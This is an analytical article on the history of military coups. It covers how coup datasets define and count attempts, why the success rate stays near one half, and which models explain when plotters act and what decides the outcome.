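# Competence at coup attempts and how plotters learn from other countries' coups

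## What counts as a coup attempt, and how many succeed

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of power from inside the state. Army officers, or sometimes ministers and other senior officials, try to remove the incumbent (the current leader or government) and put themselves or people they choose in charge. Coups were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since. Political scientists have compiled several long lists of them to study where they happen and how they end.

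About half of all recorded coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, although one would expect people who try something this difficult, in secret and against armed opponents, to fail most of the time. Plotters cannot rehearse a coup from start to finish without carrying it out, so they learn much of what matters, such as how the rest of the army will react, only on the day. If they fail, they often face prison, exile or death, and sometimes their families suffer too. Whether the success rate shows either that plotters are surprisingly competent or that coups are surprisingly easy depends a good deal on what counts as an attempt and as a success, and on how many conspiracies never got far enough for anyone to record them.

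### Drawing the line around a coup

Scholars disagree more than one might expect about which borderline cases count as coup attempts. Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier lists in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and settled on a definition that is now the usual starting point. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive, and nearly every term in that definition excludes some events.

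The plotters have to come from inside the state. This separates a coup from a revolution, which large numbers of people outside the government carry out, and from a rebel victory in a civil war. When the FMLN, a Salvadoran guerrilla movement, launched its first major offensive in 1981, rebel leaders urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government joined them, so Powell and Thyne leave the episode out. Foreigners may help but may not take the lead. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, even if they would probably not have done so without the CIA. The fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 does not count, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

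A coup attempt has to target the chief executive. When a group of Nepalese policemen revolted against their officers over bad food, it was a mutiny, because they weren't challenging the prime minister. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) distinguishes the two by motive, since mutineers typically rise against their senior officers, whereas coup plotters want political power. A self-coup (often called by its Spanish name, *autogolpe*) doesn't count either, because the sitting leader is seizing powers that the constitution withholds and nobody is trying to remove the leader.

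The attempt also has to be illegal, which rules out pressure alone. In 2008, for example, a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down, which he had a right to do. The attempt doesn't have to be violent, and most are bloodless.

Finally, a plot counts as a coup attempt only if somebody makes a visible move. Before that, its members may abandon it or the government may uncover it. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. Nobody can tell whether they would have gone through with it, and Powell and Thyne record no attempt. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments have reasons to invent them.

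A coup succeeds if the plotters seize power and keep it for at least seven days. The definition on Powell and Thyne's data page now also covers power held by the plotters' "agents", so officers can succeed by installing somebody else. The men who deposed Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days, so their coup failed. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week rule is somewhat arbitrary. They considered a test from an earlier scholar, Rosemary O'Kane, who asked whether the conspirators had installed a government of their own choosing. They rejected it because coders would have to guess at motives. For example, the officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred soldiers from standing in them, which makes it hard to tell whether they got the government they wanted. Time in power is easy to check, but the rule counts a junta that collapses on its eighth day as a success.

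### One shot for whom?

Launching a coup is close to a one-shot decision for most people who do it, because they have not faced it before and cannot expect to face it again if they fail. Plotters who do gain experience mostly gain it by succeeding. Nasser led the Egyptian coup of 1952 and then, as a member of the ruling junta, led another in 1954 to push aside General Naguib, who had taken part in the first. But some who fail get off lightly. A January 2026 article in the *Journal of Democracy* treated Brazil's conviction of its former president Jair Bolsonaro for attempting a coup as remarkable because so many other coup plotters go unpunished.

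When a country has repeated coup attempts, the incumbent may learn more from them than the plotters do. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, describes the example of Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the monarchy in 1969. A faction of his twelve-man ruling council and several army officers tried to remove him in 1975, an air force unit tried in 1980, and another group, including members of a tribe previously allied with him, tried in 1993. All three attempts failed. Gaddafi faced a different group each time, and he changed his arrangements after every attempt. He cut the council to five members after 1975 and later abolished it, and in the 1980s he built up paramilitary units alongside the regular army.

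There have been hundreds of coup attempts worldwide, many of them in public view, so a plotter who has never launched one can still know a fair amount about other people's. "One-shot" therefore describes the position of the person deciding and does not imply that the person is ignorant.

### The counts

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events drawn from the fourteen earlier lists. After merging duplicates, they checked 1,259 alleged coups against newspapers and other records and threw out roughly 810. They could find no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases. In another 167 nobody had made an overt move, and 153 were insurgent fighting. They also discarded 52 self-coups and smaller numbers of protests, assassination attempts, legal removals and invasions. After they added seven new cases, the final list had 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010. Of these,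 227 succeeded and 230 failed, a success rate of 49.7%.

The same list, extended to 2023, has 491 attempts, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. There have been more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year), so there has been about one attempt for every 25 country-years. Coup attempts are rare but succeed about half the time, which suggests that plotters choose carefully when to act.

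The most recent full count is the *Coup d'État Project* of the Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois. It covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 1,161 events, made up of 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Leaving out the conspiracies, 472 of 880 attempts succeeded (53.6%). There is no settled total up to today. According to a note of 29 August 2026 on the Powell and Thyne data page, a new attempt took place in Niger that day, its outcome is still to be coded, and "substantial revisions" are to be expected in the coming weeks.

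The Cline Center counts more kinds of events as coups than Powell and Thyne do, including self-coups and coups initiated by rebels. It classes the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup". It also sometimes reclassifies events. In 2024 it moved a Brazilian case of December 2022 from attempts to conspiracies.

Another dataset, Coup Agency and Mechanisms, built by Albrecht and his co-authors, covers only coups by military officers and requires plotters to hold power for ten days. The Colpus dataset, by John Chin and two colleagues, also starts in 1946. Timoneda and colleagues report from it that about half of all attempts failed and that nearly three-quarters took place in dictatorships. The list kept by the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation, differs most from the others. Under the rules in Marshall and Marshall's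 *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (2016), the new executive must exercise effective authority for at least a month, and the coup must bring a substantial change of leadership and policy. The list excludes countries that have never reached half a million people. By November 2017 it had 225 successes and 328 failures, according to DeSilver's Pew Research Center article *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* (2017).

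| List | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| The same list, updated | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Center for Systemic Peace, from DeSilver | 1946–2017 | 553 | 225 | 40.7% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

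Some of these rows have similar totals but count different events. Albrecht and colleagues started from the Powell and Thyne list and finished with nearly the same total, but they dropped 34 events and added 37. Some of the dropped events were mutinies, some had civilian leaders, and for others the researchers could not identify the plotters. The two teams therefore disagreed about 71 events despite using similar definitions.

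The Center for Systemic Peace's success rate is about ten points below the rest. From 1950 to 2017, its list has 530 attempts and 210 successes (40%), while Powell and Thyne's has 475 attempts and 235 successes (49%). Dividing the Center's successes by Powell and Thyne's attempts gives 44%, as does dividing Powell and Thyne's successes by the Center's attempts. So about half of the gap comes from the Center's stricter view of success and about half from its longer list of failures. Its view is stricter in other ways besides requiring a month in power. When Blaise Compaoré fell in Burkina Faso in October 2014, amid mass protests, the head of the armed forces announced a transitional government before Compaoré had resigned. Marshall and Marshall classify this as a coerced resignation rather than a coup.

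### Has success become rarer or more common?

Observers agree that coup attempts have become less frequent, but press reports have disagreed about whether they succeed more often. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, Quartz published *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*. About a year later, in November 2017, DeSilver reported that the success rate had fallen from well over half in 1946–69 to a quarter of the 24 attempts so far in the 2010s.

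Quartz and DeSilver both reported their sources accurately. Quartz relied on Powell and Thyne's 2011 article, which found that 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003 had succeeded. DeSilver used the Center for Systemic Peace's list for the years from 2010. The two claims are based on different lists and definitions of success, and they cover almost entirely different years. Both predate the run of African coups that began in 2020.

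Both figures also rest on too few events to be strong evidence that anything had changed. If every attempt had an even chance of success, 12 or more out of 18 would still succeed about 12% of the time. DeSilver's figure of 6 successes out of 24 would be less likely at even odds, but the Center's own long-run success rate is about 40%, and at that rate 6 or fewer would succeed about 10% of the time.

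The spike in the success rate after 2003 did not turn out to be the start of a trend. Subtracting the older Powell and Thyne totals from the later ones gives about 8 successes in 18 attempts for 2011 to 2017 and about 10 in 16 for 2018 to 2023, or 18 in 34 (53%) overall. These figures are rough because revisions to older cases also change the totals. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which uses Cline Center data, likewise finds that the success rate was comparatively stable from 1950 to 2021 while attempts declined. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) seeks to explain why the rate stays near one-half and hardly changes as attempts fall sharply.

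The falling rate in the Center for Systemic Peace's list could still be real. If more juntas now lose power in their second, third or fourth week than used to, perhaps because foreign governments react faster, the change would show up under a one-month rule but not under a one-week rule. The published totals are not enough to tell whether this has happened. The one-week series is more relevant to whether plotters can take power at all, and it has been roughly flat.

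### Behind the average

An overall success rate of one-half could mean that every plotter faced even odds, or that half were nearly certain to win and the other half nearly certain to lose. The obvious way to look for such differences is to compare countries.

Countries differ in how many coup attempts they have. Bolivia had 23 between 1950 and 1984, and Sudan had 17 between 1955 and 2023. Mexico had none during its authoritarian period from 1917 to 2000. The eleven countries with the most attempts account for 154 of the 491 on the Powell and Thyne list.

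Success rates also vary widely among those eleven countries. Plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela. If each attempt had an even chance of success, the probability of 13 straight failures would be 1 in 8,192, which looks like very strong evidence that something about Venezuela makes coups fail.

Venezuela's 13 straight failures are weaker evidence than that, because Venezuela was singled out for having the most extreme record in the list, and a long enough list will always include some country that looks strange. If every attempt had even odds, the chance that at least one of the eleven countries would have only failures is about 1 in 340, or about 1 in 170 if we also count a country with only successes. That is still improbable, so Venezuelan plotters probably did face worse than even odds. But they need not have been hopeless, since 13 failures in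 a row would happen about one time in 18 even if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success.

Haiti's nine successes in 13 attempts need no special explanation, because 13 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 13% of the time. Without Venezuela, the other ten countries differ from one another about as much as ten sets of coin tosses would. (The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far counts stray from what chance predicts, is 9.4, and chance alone would give about 10.) Plotters succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts in Argentina and 8 of 12 in Thailand, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference between the two countries.

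Coup attempts succeed at similar rates in most regions. Powell and Thyne found that 51.5% of attempts succeeded in Africa, 48.3% in the Americas, 55.9% in Asia and 45.8% in the Middle East. The rate in Europe was lower, at 33.3%, but there were only 12 attempts there. The conditions that make a coup likely to happen evidently differ from those that make it likely to succeed. In the data that Baker and colleagues use, countries are on average distinctly poorer in years with coup activity than in years without it, but average income is almost identical in years with successful coups and years with failed ones.

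Success rates differ greatly depending on who the plotters are. Albrecht and colleagues sorted coups by whether their leaders belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, or were "combat officers", soldiers (mostly of middle and lower rank) with no share in political power. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (about 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29% (about 83 of 286). Combining the two groups gives the familiar figure of 48%, so on this evidence the average is a poor guide to either group's chances.

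The overall success rate can also change because the mix of leaders changes, even if no group gets better or worse at coups. Combat officers led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000, a slightly larger share than before. If each group's success rate stayed the same, that shift alone would lower the overall rate from 48% to about 45%.

### Missing failures and invented plots

All of these rates depend on the lists being accurate. The lists might be wrong in several ways, some of which would make the rates too high and others too low.

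On a fixed list of attempts, requiring plotters to hold power for longer than seven days can lower the success rate but never raise it. Going from seven days to ten seems to make little difference, since Albrecht and his co-authors find a rate close to Powell and Thyne's. A one-month threshold may matter more, but the Center for Systemic Peace's list differs in too many other ways to tell how much of its lower rate is due to the threshold.

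Failed attempts missing from the data are probably the bigger problem. A few dozen soldiers whom loyal troops quickly arrested are much easier to overlook than the fall of a government, particularly in a country with no foreign correspondents. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is comprehensive, but they describe their coverage of failed attempts as good and their coverage of plots as more questionable. If failures are missing more often than successes, the published success rates are too high.

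Powell and Thyne tested for reporting bias by checking whether the events they could not verify came disproportionately from certain regions or periods, and found no statistically significant pattern. But this test would not detect failures that were missing at the same rate everywhere. A crude limit on the success rate is more informative. If all 171 events for which they found no evidence were real attempts that failed, the success rate for 1950 to 2010 would be 227 out of 628, or 36%. Some of those 171 were data-entry errors in older lists, so counting them all as failures goes too far, although there may also be failures that no list included.

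The growth of the Cline Center's data also suggests that people find more failed coups the harder they look. The version to the end of 2023 had 1,000 events, of which the Cline Center classed 443 as realised coups, 352 as failed attempts and 205 as conspiracies. By February 2026 there were 161 more. Some were new events, but the Cline Center took 66 from those Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus. The net additions were 29 realised coups, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies, which lowered the success rate per attempt from 55.7% to 53.6%.

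Governments sometimes report coup plots that never existed. Powell and Thyne quote an earlier scholar, Harvey Kebschull, on plots that were "deliberately contrived nonsense", spread so that a regime could declare an emergency or crush a particular group. Marshall and Marshall keep a separate category for alleged plots, which the authorities often use to justify repressing opposition leaders. Invented plots don't affect the success rate per attempt as long as coders count only overt moves. But if an incumbent faked a coup attempt with real soldiers in the streets, and coders took it at face value, they would record it as a failed attempt, which would lower the rate. Faked attempts are harder to arrange than invented plots, so they are presumably much rarer and should have little effect on a list of several hundred attempts.

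### Success per attempt and success per plot

Even a perfect list of coup attempts would leave out plotters who never got as far as trying. This does not matter for measuring how often coups succeed once they have begun. But measuring how often conspirators end up in power requires counting all plots, and that rate could be very different.

Suppose, for illustration, that for every plot launched, three others end early because the conspirators give up or the government finds them out. Then 400 plots yield 100 attempts. If half of those attempts succeed, the success rate is 50% per attempt but 12.5% per plot, or 50 out of 400. In general, if *s* is the success rate per attempt and *k* is the number of plots that end early for each one launched, the success rate per plot is *s* / (1 + *k*).

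The same calculation can be done with the Cline Center's counts of recorded plots. There are 281 conspiracies and 880 attempts, so *k* is about 0.32, and 472 successes out of 1,161 events is 40.7%. This almost certainly overestimates the success rate per plot, because it includes only conspiracies that somebody discovered and recorded. A few of those may be government inventions, but they are very unlikely to outnumber the plots that left no trace.

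Even specialists can easily confuse the two rates. Baker and colleagues report 376 country-years with a successful coup and 463 with a failed one, a success rate of 45%. They used a pre-2024 version of the Cline Center data, but the 2024 release has only 352 failed attempts, and grouping events by country and year cannot raise that number. They most likely counted conspiracies as failures. If so, their 45% is closer to a success rate per recorded plot (443 of the 1,000 events in the 2024 release, or 44%) than to one per attempt, and their finding that success has been stable concerns a mixture of the two rates.

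Some plots end early because the conspirators give up, and others because the government uncovers them. Conspirators who quietly give up usually keep their lives and jobs and may try again, so abandoned plots shouldn't be counted as defeats. Those who are discovered can suffer much as if they had launched the coup and lost. Suppose that, in the example, the conspirators abandon two of every three plots that end early and the government uncovers the third. The 400 plots then include 100 attempts and 100 discoveries. Of those 200 groups, 50 win, which is a success rate of 25%.

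The same imaginary record therefore gives a success rate of 50%, 25% or 12.5%, depending on whether one counts only the groups that acted, those that either acted or were stopped first, or all the groups that ever conspired. Only the first rate can be estimated with much confidence from the real record. The true value of *k* is unknown and will probably remain so, because officers who discuss a coup and then decide against it have good reason to keep quiet.

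## Why plotters launch when they do, and what that does to the success rate

Most conspirators can choose when to act, so the recorded attempts are mainly plots that someone judged promising, along with some that events forced them to launch. The effect of this selection on the success rate depends on how good the odds must look before people will risk their lives.

### The launch threshold

Suppose that winning is worth *B* to the plotters, failing costs them *C*, and carrying on as before is worth 0. If the probability of success is *p*, launching is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is at least as good as doing nothing when

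*p* ≥ *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the launch threshold, the lowest probability of success at which plotters prefer to act. If failing is three times as bad as winning is good (*B* = 1, *C* = 3), the threshold is 75%.

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, take this approach from the economics of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain against the risk of punishment, and use it to sort the many proposed causes of coups. *B* is larger where control of the state brings control of natural resources, or where the government has cut the army's budget and a new government could restore it. *C* is larger under repressive regimes, which are more likely to exile, torture or execute plotters who fail. Most of the proposed causes act by changing *p*. Baker and colleagues reach the same expression for each person deciding whether to join a coup. The least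 confident participant must believe the chance of success is at least 1 / (1 + benefit/cost), which is *C* / (*B* + *C*) rearranged.

Waiting is rarely worth exactly nothing, however. If the plotters fear that the police are closing in, waiting carries an expected loss, *A*, and they should launch when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* is at least −*A*. The threshold then falls to

(*C* − *A*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 1, *C* = 3 and *A* = 1, it drops from 75% to 50%. Plotters would face an expected loss of 1 if they saw a one-in-three chance of arrest and thought arrest would be as bad as a failed coup.

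Plotters can also gain by waiting. Suppose they have the same *B* and *C*, no fear of arrest and an 80% chance of success today. Launching now is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If there is an even chance that their odds will rise to 95% next month, and they can otherwise drop the plan without harm, waiting is worth half of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.4, so they should wait. Patient plotters whose secret is safe will therefore wait for a chance of success above *C* / (*B* + *C*), while plotters who are being hunted will launch at a lower one.

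### A success rate set by the plotters

Capozza argues that the success rate shows very little about the governments that plotters attack, because coups are "launched, not drawn". A core of plotters moves as soon as its chances justify the risk of hanging, so the share of attempts that succeed measures the plotters' own ratio of risk to reward.

If a plot's chance of success rises one percentage point at a time, as more officers join and the incumbent loses supporters, plotters who wait for a 50% chance will launch when they reach it and win half the time. If every government in the world then became harder to overthrow, fewer plots would reach 50%, so there would be fewer attempts, but half of those attempts would still succeed. This would explain why the success rate has barely moved while attempts have become much rarer.

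On this account, a success rate near one half means that, for the plotters who act, failing is about as bad as winning is good, both compared with waiting. But any success rate can be converted into a ratio of the loss from failing to the gain from winning. A rate of 75% would imply a ratio of three to one, and a rate of 90% would imply nine to one. The account therefore needs a separate reason to expect a ratio near one.

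Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, concludes that plotters need at least a 50% chance of success. This rests on the assumption that the value of ruling a country and the loss of one's life are roughly equal, which Qi makes because neither can be measured. That is a poor reason to treat them as equal, but Qi's example of the 1979 coup in Ghana is more helpful. Its leaders were likely to die if they failed and to execute others if they won. When each side expects to be at the other's mercy, the stakes of winning and losing may well be similar.

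Capozza models a coup as a contest within the elite, in which arms, command and closeness to the centre of power matter but numbers do not. The winners purge the losers, so undecided officers have reason to pick a side early instead of letting others take the risk. A reputation for brutality can help a junta at first, but if people fear the junta enough, it is not worth joining. At the extreme, coups stop because terror has left the state worthless to anyone who might seize it. Capozza also distinguishes indiscriminate terror, which topples regimes, from selective terror, which protects them. Indiscriminate terror lowers the threshold for launching a coup because it makes waiting dangerous for everybody, including officers who had not considered one, whereas selective terror mostly makes plotting riskier.

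Capozza adds that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rates. Albrecht and colleagues found that members of the political elite succeeded 76% of the time and combat officers 29%. This fits Capozza's finding if the elite plotters are ministers and junta members with few troops of their own, though the category also includes chiefs of staff. If those rates were the lowest chances of success each group would accept, failure would be about 3.2 times as bad as winning is good for the elite plotters and only 0.4 times as bad for the combat officers. That could be right, because a defence minister has a great deal to lose and only one step left to climb, while a captain has less to lose and further to climb. But defence ministers may simply have better odds from the start, well above any minimum they would accept.

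### When the odds arrive in jumps

The average success rate can be higher than the minimum chance of success plotters require, because their chances can jump past that threshold. If plotters would settle for 50% and a rival commander's death raises their chances from 30% to 80%, they launch at 80%. The success rate equals the threshold only if plotters launch just as their chances reach it.

Suppose that each plot gets a single opening, with odds of success equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and that the plotters go ahead if they see odds of at least 50%. Half of the plots become attempts, and those attempts have an average chance of 75%. If stronger governments then narrow the range to between 0 and 60%, only one plot in six goes ahead, and the average chance falls to 55%. So if odds jump in this way, the success rate should fall along with the number of attempts as governments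 get stronger. The success rate has not fallen, which is some evidence for Capozza's view that odds change gradually, although a different distribution of odds across openings could also leave the average unchanged.

Jumps in the odds of success are also hard to reconcile with Qi's threshold, under which plotters wait for at least a 50% chance. If nobody launched below 50% and jumps lifted some plotters' odds above it, the average success rate would be above 50%, but in Qi's data it is 49.9%. Some plotters must have acted on worse odds. Qi acknowledges this and suggests that they were irrational or trying to save themselves.

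### Modelling attempts and outcomes together

A study that looks only at attempts can mistake the effects of selection for the effects of whatever it is studying. Several researchers have therefore modelled the decision to launch and the outcome together. Qi's study, which belongs to the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, starts from a striking contrast between kinds of regime. These rates follow from Qi's counts for 1950 to 2023, leaving out a small mixed category:

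| Regime | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| Personalist (one dominant leader) | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant-party | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 51.6% |

Military regimes face coup attempts more than seven times as often as democracies do, but about the same share of attempts succeeds in both. The success rates in the table differ by less than chance would typically produce in groups of these sizes. We would expect this if regime type affected how often plots reach the threshold, while the threshold itself was much the same everywhere.

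Qi then estimated a double probit model with sample selection. A probit model converts a weighted sum of characteristics, such as income and type of regime, into a probability. Qi's model has two such equations, one for whether a country has a coup attempt in a given year and one for whether the attempt succeeds. The correlation between the unmeasured influences on the two outcomes is written ρ (rho). If ρ is positive, unmeasured influences that encourage attempts also help them succeed, which would happen if plotters could spot opportunities that scholars cannot see.

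In the first equation, military and personalist regimes were clearly more prone to attempts than dominant-party regimes, and richer or faster-growing countries were less prone. In the second, most coefficients were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though attempts in richer countries did seem to fail more often. Qi takes the shortage of clear predictors as support for the selection account, since plotters have already weighed the conditions by the time they move. That may be right, but with only a few hundred attempts and some crude measures, the result could look the same even if conditions mattered a good deal. The estimate of ρ was 0.709 with a p-value of 0.445, so a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 45% of the time if the true value were zero. That is too uncertain to establish whether plotters see more than scholars do.

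One difficulty is that a model like this works best with a factor that affects whether coups are attempted but not whether they succeed. Qi uses the number of previous coups, but in Qi's results this barely predicts attempts, and the relationship is negative. Gassebner and colleagues, who tested 66 proposed causes in more than three million regressions, found previous coups to be among the most reliable predictors of new ones. Previous coups may also directly affect whether later attempts succeed. Gaddafi, for example, rearranged his regime after each attempt to remove him.

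Jonathan Powell, of the Powell and Thyne list, had earlier used a selection model in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), with worldwide data from 1961 to 2000. He studied coup-proofing, the measures governments take to make coups harder to organise or win. Counterbalancing, which divides armed force among separate bodies that can check one another, should make soldiers less able to mount a coup. Generous funding should make them less willing, but better-equipped soldiers should also be more likely to win if they do move. Powell found that both measures deterred coups and that the army's characteristics mattered far more than the economy.

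Well-funded armies may also succeed more often because their officers have a higher threshold for acting. These officers have more to lose and less to gain from a coup, so they need better odds. A higher success rate would therefore not show whether money had made them more capable or only more selective. Counterbalancing lowers the odds of success without changing the odds plotters require. If the odds rise gradually toward the plotters' threshold, counterbalancing should reduce the number of attempts but not their success rate.

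In Baker and colleagues' model, an attempt occurs whenever people expect to benefit from the incumbent's removal, and the regime's strength affects only whether the attempt succeeds. When they simulate weaker regimes, attempts stay at 398 while successes rise from 173 to about 200. The number of attempts stays the same because the model assumes it will, so this result is not evidence about real plotters. In Capozza's model, plotters consider their chances before they act, so a stronger regime faces fewer attempts, but the success rate stays much the same. Baker and colleagues therefore have to attribute the decline in coups to smaller benefits, while in Capozza's model it could also come from governments that are harder to overthrow. Records of attempts and outcomes cannot by themselves show which explanation is right, because Baker and colleagues had to assume that strength doesn't affect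 attempts before they could estimate anything.

### If failure can be fatal, why is the rate not higher?

Someone who values winning at 1 and death at -9 should want a 90% chance of winning before acting. A success rate of one half looks far too low for people risking execution.

Some of the gap may come from who the plotters are. Most officers may well need a 90% or better chance of success before they would act, and so never launch a coup. Those who do are disproportionately people who want power very badly or mind the danger less than most, and the success rate reflects how they weigh the gain against the danger, not how the typical officer does. Failure is also less reliably fatal than people assume, since some failed plotters go unpunished. The three main explanations beyond these are that the plotters were trying to escape something worse, misjudged their chances, or stood to gain an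 enormous amount.

The best-documented cases are coups launched out of fear of a purge. In 1971 President Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, but Amin still had the support of most of the army and overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement and controlled the key state buildings within 17 hours.

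Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, formally models the choice such officers face. They compare their chance of removing the dictator now with their chance after a purge. Losing the ability to remove him hurts them even if they never attempt a coup, because he shares resources with them only as long as they could plausibly overthrow him. Suppose they have a 30% chance today and would have a 60% chance later if the dictator left them alone. They will tolerate a purge that lowers their later chance to 40%, but they will attempt a coup now if the purge would lower it to 20%.

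This shows how sensible people could launch coups that will probably fail, but Sudduth's main finding suggests this may be uncommon. A dictator who understands the officers' choice will purge them when they are too weak to hit back. Using data on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, Sudduth found that dictators tend to purge when their rivals are temporarily weak, especially just after taking power in a coup. Purges would then provoke coups mostly when the dictator misjudged, as Obote and Sharif did, and in those cases the plotters' odds may have been rather good. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, expects armies to attempt fewer coups once a purge is complete, because loyal and often less competent men have replaced the officers who might have led one.

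Overconfidence would also lower the success rate, even if plotters aren't overconfident by temperament, because those who overestimate their chances are more likely to launch. Suppose that every plot has a 50% chance of success, and that a third of plotters estimate it at 25%, a third at 50% and a third at 75%, so the estimates are right on average. If plotters need an estimate of at least 75% to act, only the most optimistic third will launch, and they will win half the time when they expected to win three times in four. Plotters who understood this would lower their estimates, but people who have never launched a coup have had no chance to learn how far off their estimates tend to be.

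Using a model, Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that the noise in each participant's impression of the regime's strength is typically about 1.75 times the spread in strength that country characteristics leave unexplained. With information that poor, a careful participant would give their own impression only about a quarter of the weight and rely for the rest on what is generally true of such regimes. The estimate is shaky because it depends on treating 198 "conspiratorial" cases, all of which failed, as attempts that hardly anyone joined. Many were probably plots that never became attempts. Without them, 376 of the remaining 641 cases (59%) succeeded.

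The third explanation is the size of the prize. If a plotter values ruling the country as much as his life, *B* equals *C* and he will accept even odds. The models differ on the effect of large rewards. In the simple threshold model, they make plotters accept worse odds, which lowers the success rate. In Baker and colleagues' model, they also draw in more participants, which makes success more likely. A large prize could therefore explain a low success rate only if the first effect outweighs the second.

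The gap also varies greatly by rank. Elite officers succeed 76% of the time, which is about the chance of success plotters should demand if failure is three times as bad as winning is good. Combat officers succeed only 29% of the time, which is hard to explain. With the same stakes, fear of arrest could account for their record only if they typically saw about a 60% chance of being caught while they waited. A large prize could account for it only if winning was about two and a half times as good as failure was bad. Neither seems likely in the typical case, so overconfidence probably explains a good part of it. Junior officers also know less about what generals and ministers will do, which would make their estimates noisier and the selection for optimism stronger.

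The most direct evidence for separating these explanations would be a record of what plotters thought of their chances before they moved, from intercepted messages or testimony about what they told one another. If they expected to win 80% of the time and won 50%, they were overconfident. If they privately gave themselves even odds and went ahead anyway, fear or ambition is the better explanation. Memoirs are much less useful, because winners write more of them and people tend to believe afterwards that they foresaw the result.

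A coup's timing would help show whether its leaders acted out of fear. Coups launched within days of a dismissal, an arrest or a leak should succeed less often than coups whose leaders were under no pressure. Researchers could test this by matching the dates of purges and coups, though they would have to account for the possibility that a dismissal itself weakened the plotters.

Differences in punishment offer a test of the threshold account. If plotters weigh the punishment for failure, coups against harsh regimes should succeed more often, because only good prospects would justify the risk. Qi's figures show no sign of this, with success rates of 51.6% in democracies and 49.3% everywhere else. Either plotters don't weigh punishment this way, or harsh regimes also make waiting more dangerous and the two effects roughly cancel out. The second explanation is plausible, since a government that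 executes failed plotters probably treats suspects harshly too, but its consistency with the theory isn't enough reason to accept it.

### What the rate shows about skill

Two groups of officers might each launch a coup once their chance of success reaches 50%. If one is better at quietly winning people over, and this adds 20 percentage points to its chance, it can act when circumstances alone offer 30%, so it launches more often. But if the odds rise gradually, each group launches as soon as its chance reaches 50%, and both win half the time. The difference in skill would affect the share of their plots that become attempts, and so the success rate per plot, which nobody can measure well. For the same reason, plotters and the governments they face could both have improved a great deal since 1950 while the success rate stayed flat.

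The police also affect which plots become coup attempts. Careless conspirators talk to the wrong person and go to prison before they can launch anything, so those who do launch are more discreet than plotters in general. A group that avoids getting caught can end up among the recorded attempts without having judged its moment well.

Still, if the people who launch coups were typically hopeless at it, or if their estimates of their chances were mostly fantasy, far more than half of attempts would fail. Among those who acted, most of them for the first time, ability and circumstances together were enough about half the time. This rate does not measure how a randomly chosen officer would do if he were forced to try on a date he had not chosen. His chances would presumably be much worse.

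## What decides the outcome once a coup has begun

Most of the army usually knows nothing about a coup until it starts. Officers outside the plot then have to decide, often within hours, whether to help, resist or stay in their barracks. Their choices largely settle the result. Scholars disagree about what drives those choices. Some treat a coup as a battle that the stronger force wins, and others as a kind of election that the more popular cause wins. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly join whichever side they expect other officers to join.

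### Force, popularity and expectations

The best-known version of the view that coups are battles is Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook, which stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, summarises Singh's objection that the two sides belong to the same army and hope to run the same country afterwards, so neither wants to wreck it. A side that starts losing usually surrenders or flees. In August 1991 the Soviet plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but they cancelled their attack on the parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

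Still, coups often involve violence and not only the threat of it. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019) reports that people die in just under half of coup attempts. Few coups turn into sustained fighting, but that is the only sense in which the usual claim that they are rarely bloody is true.

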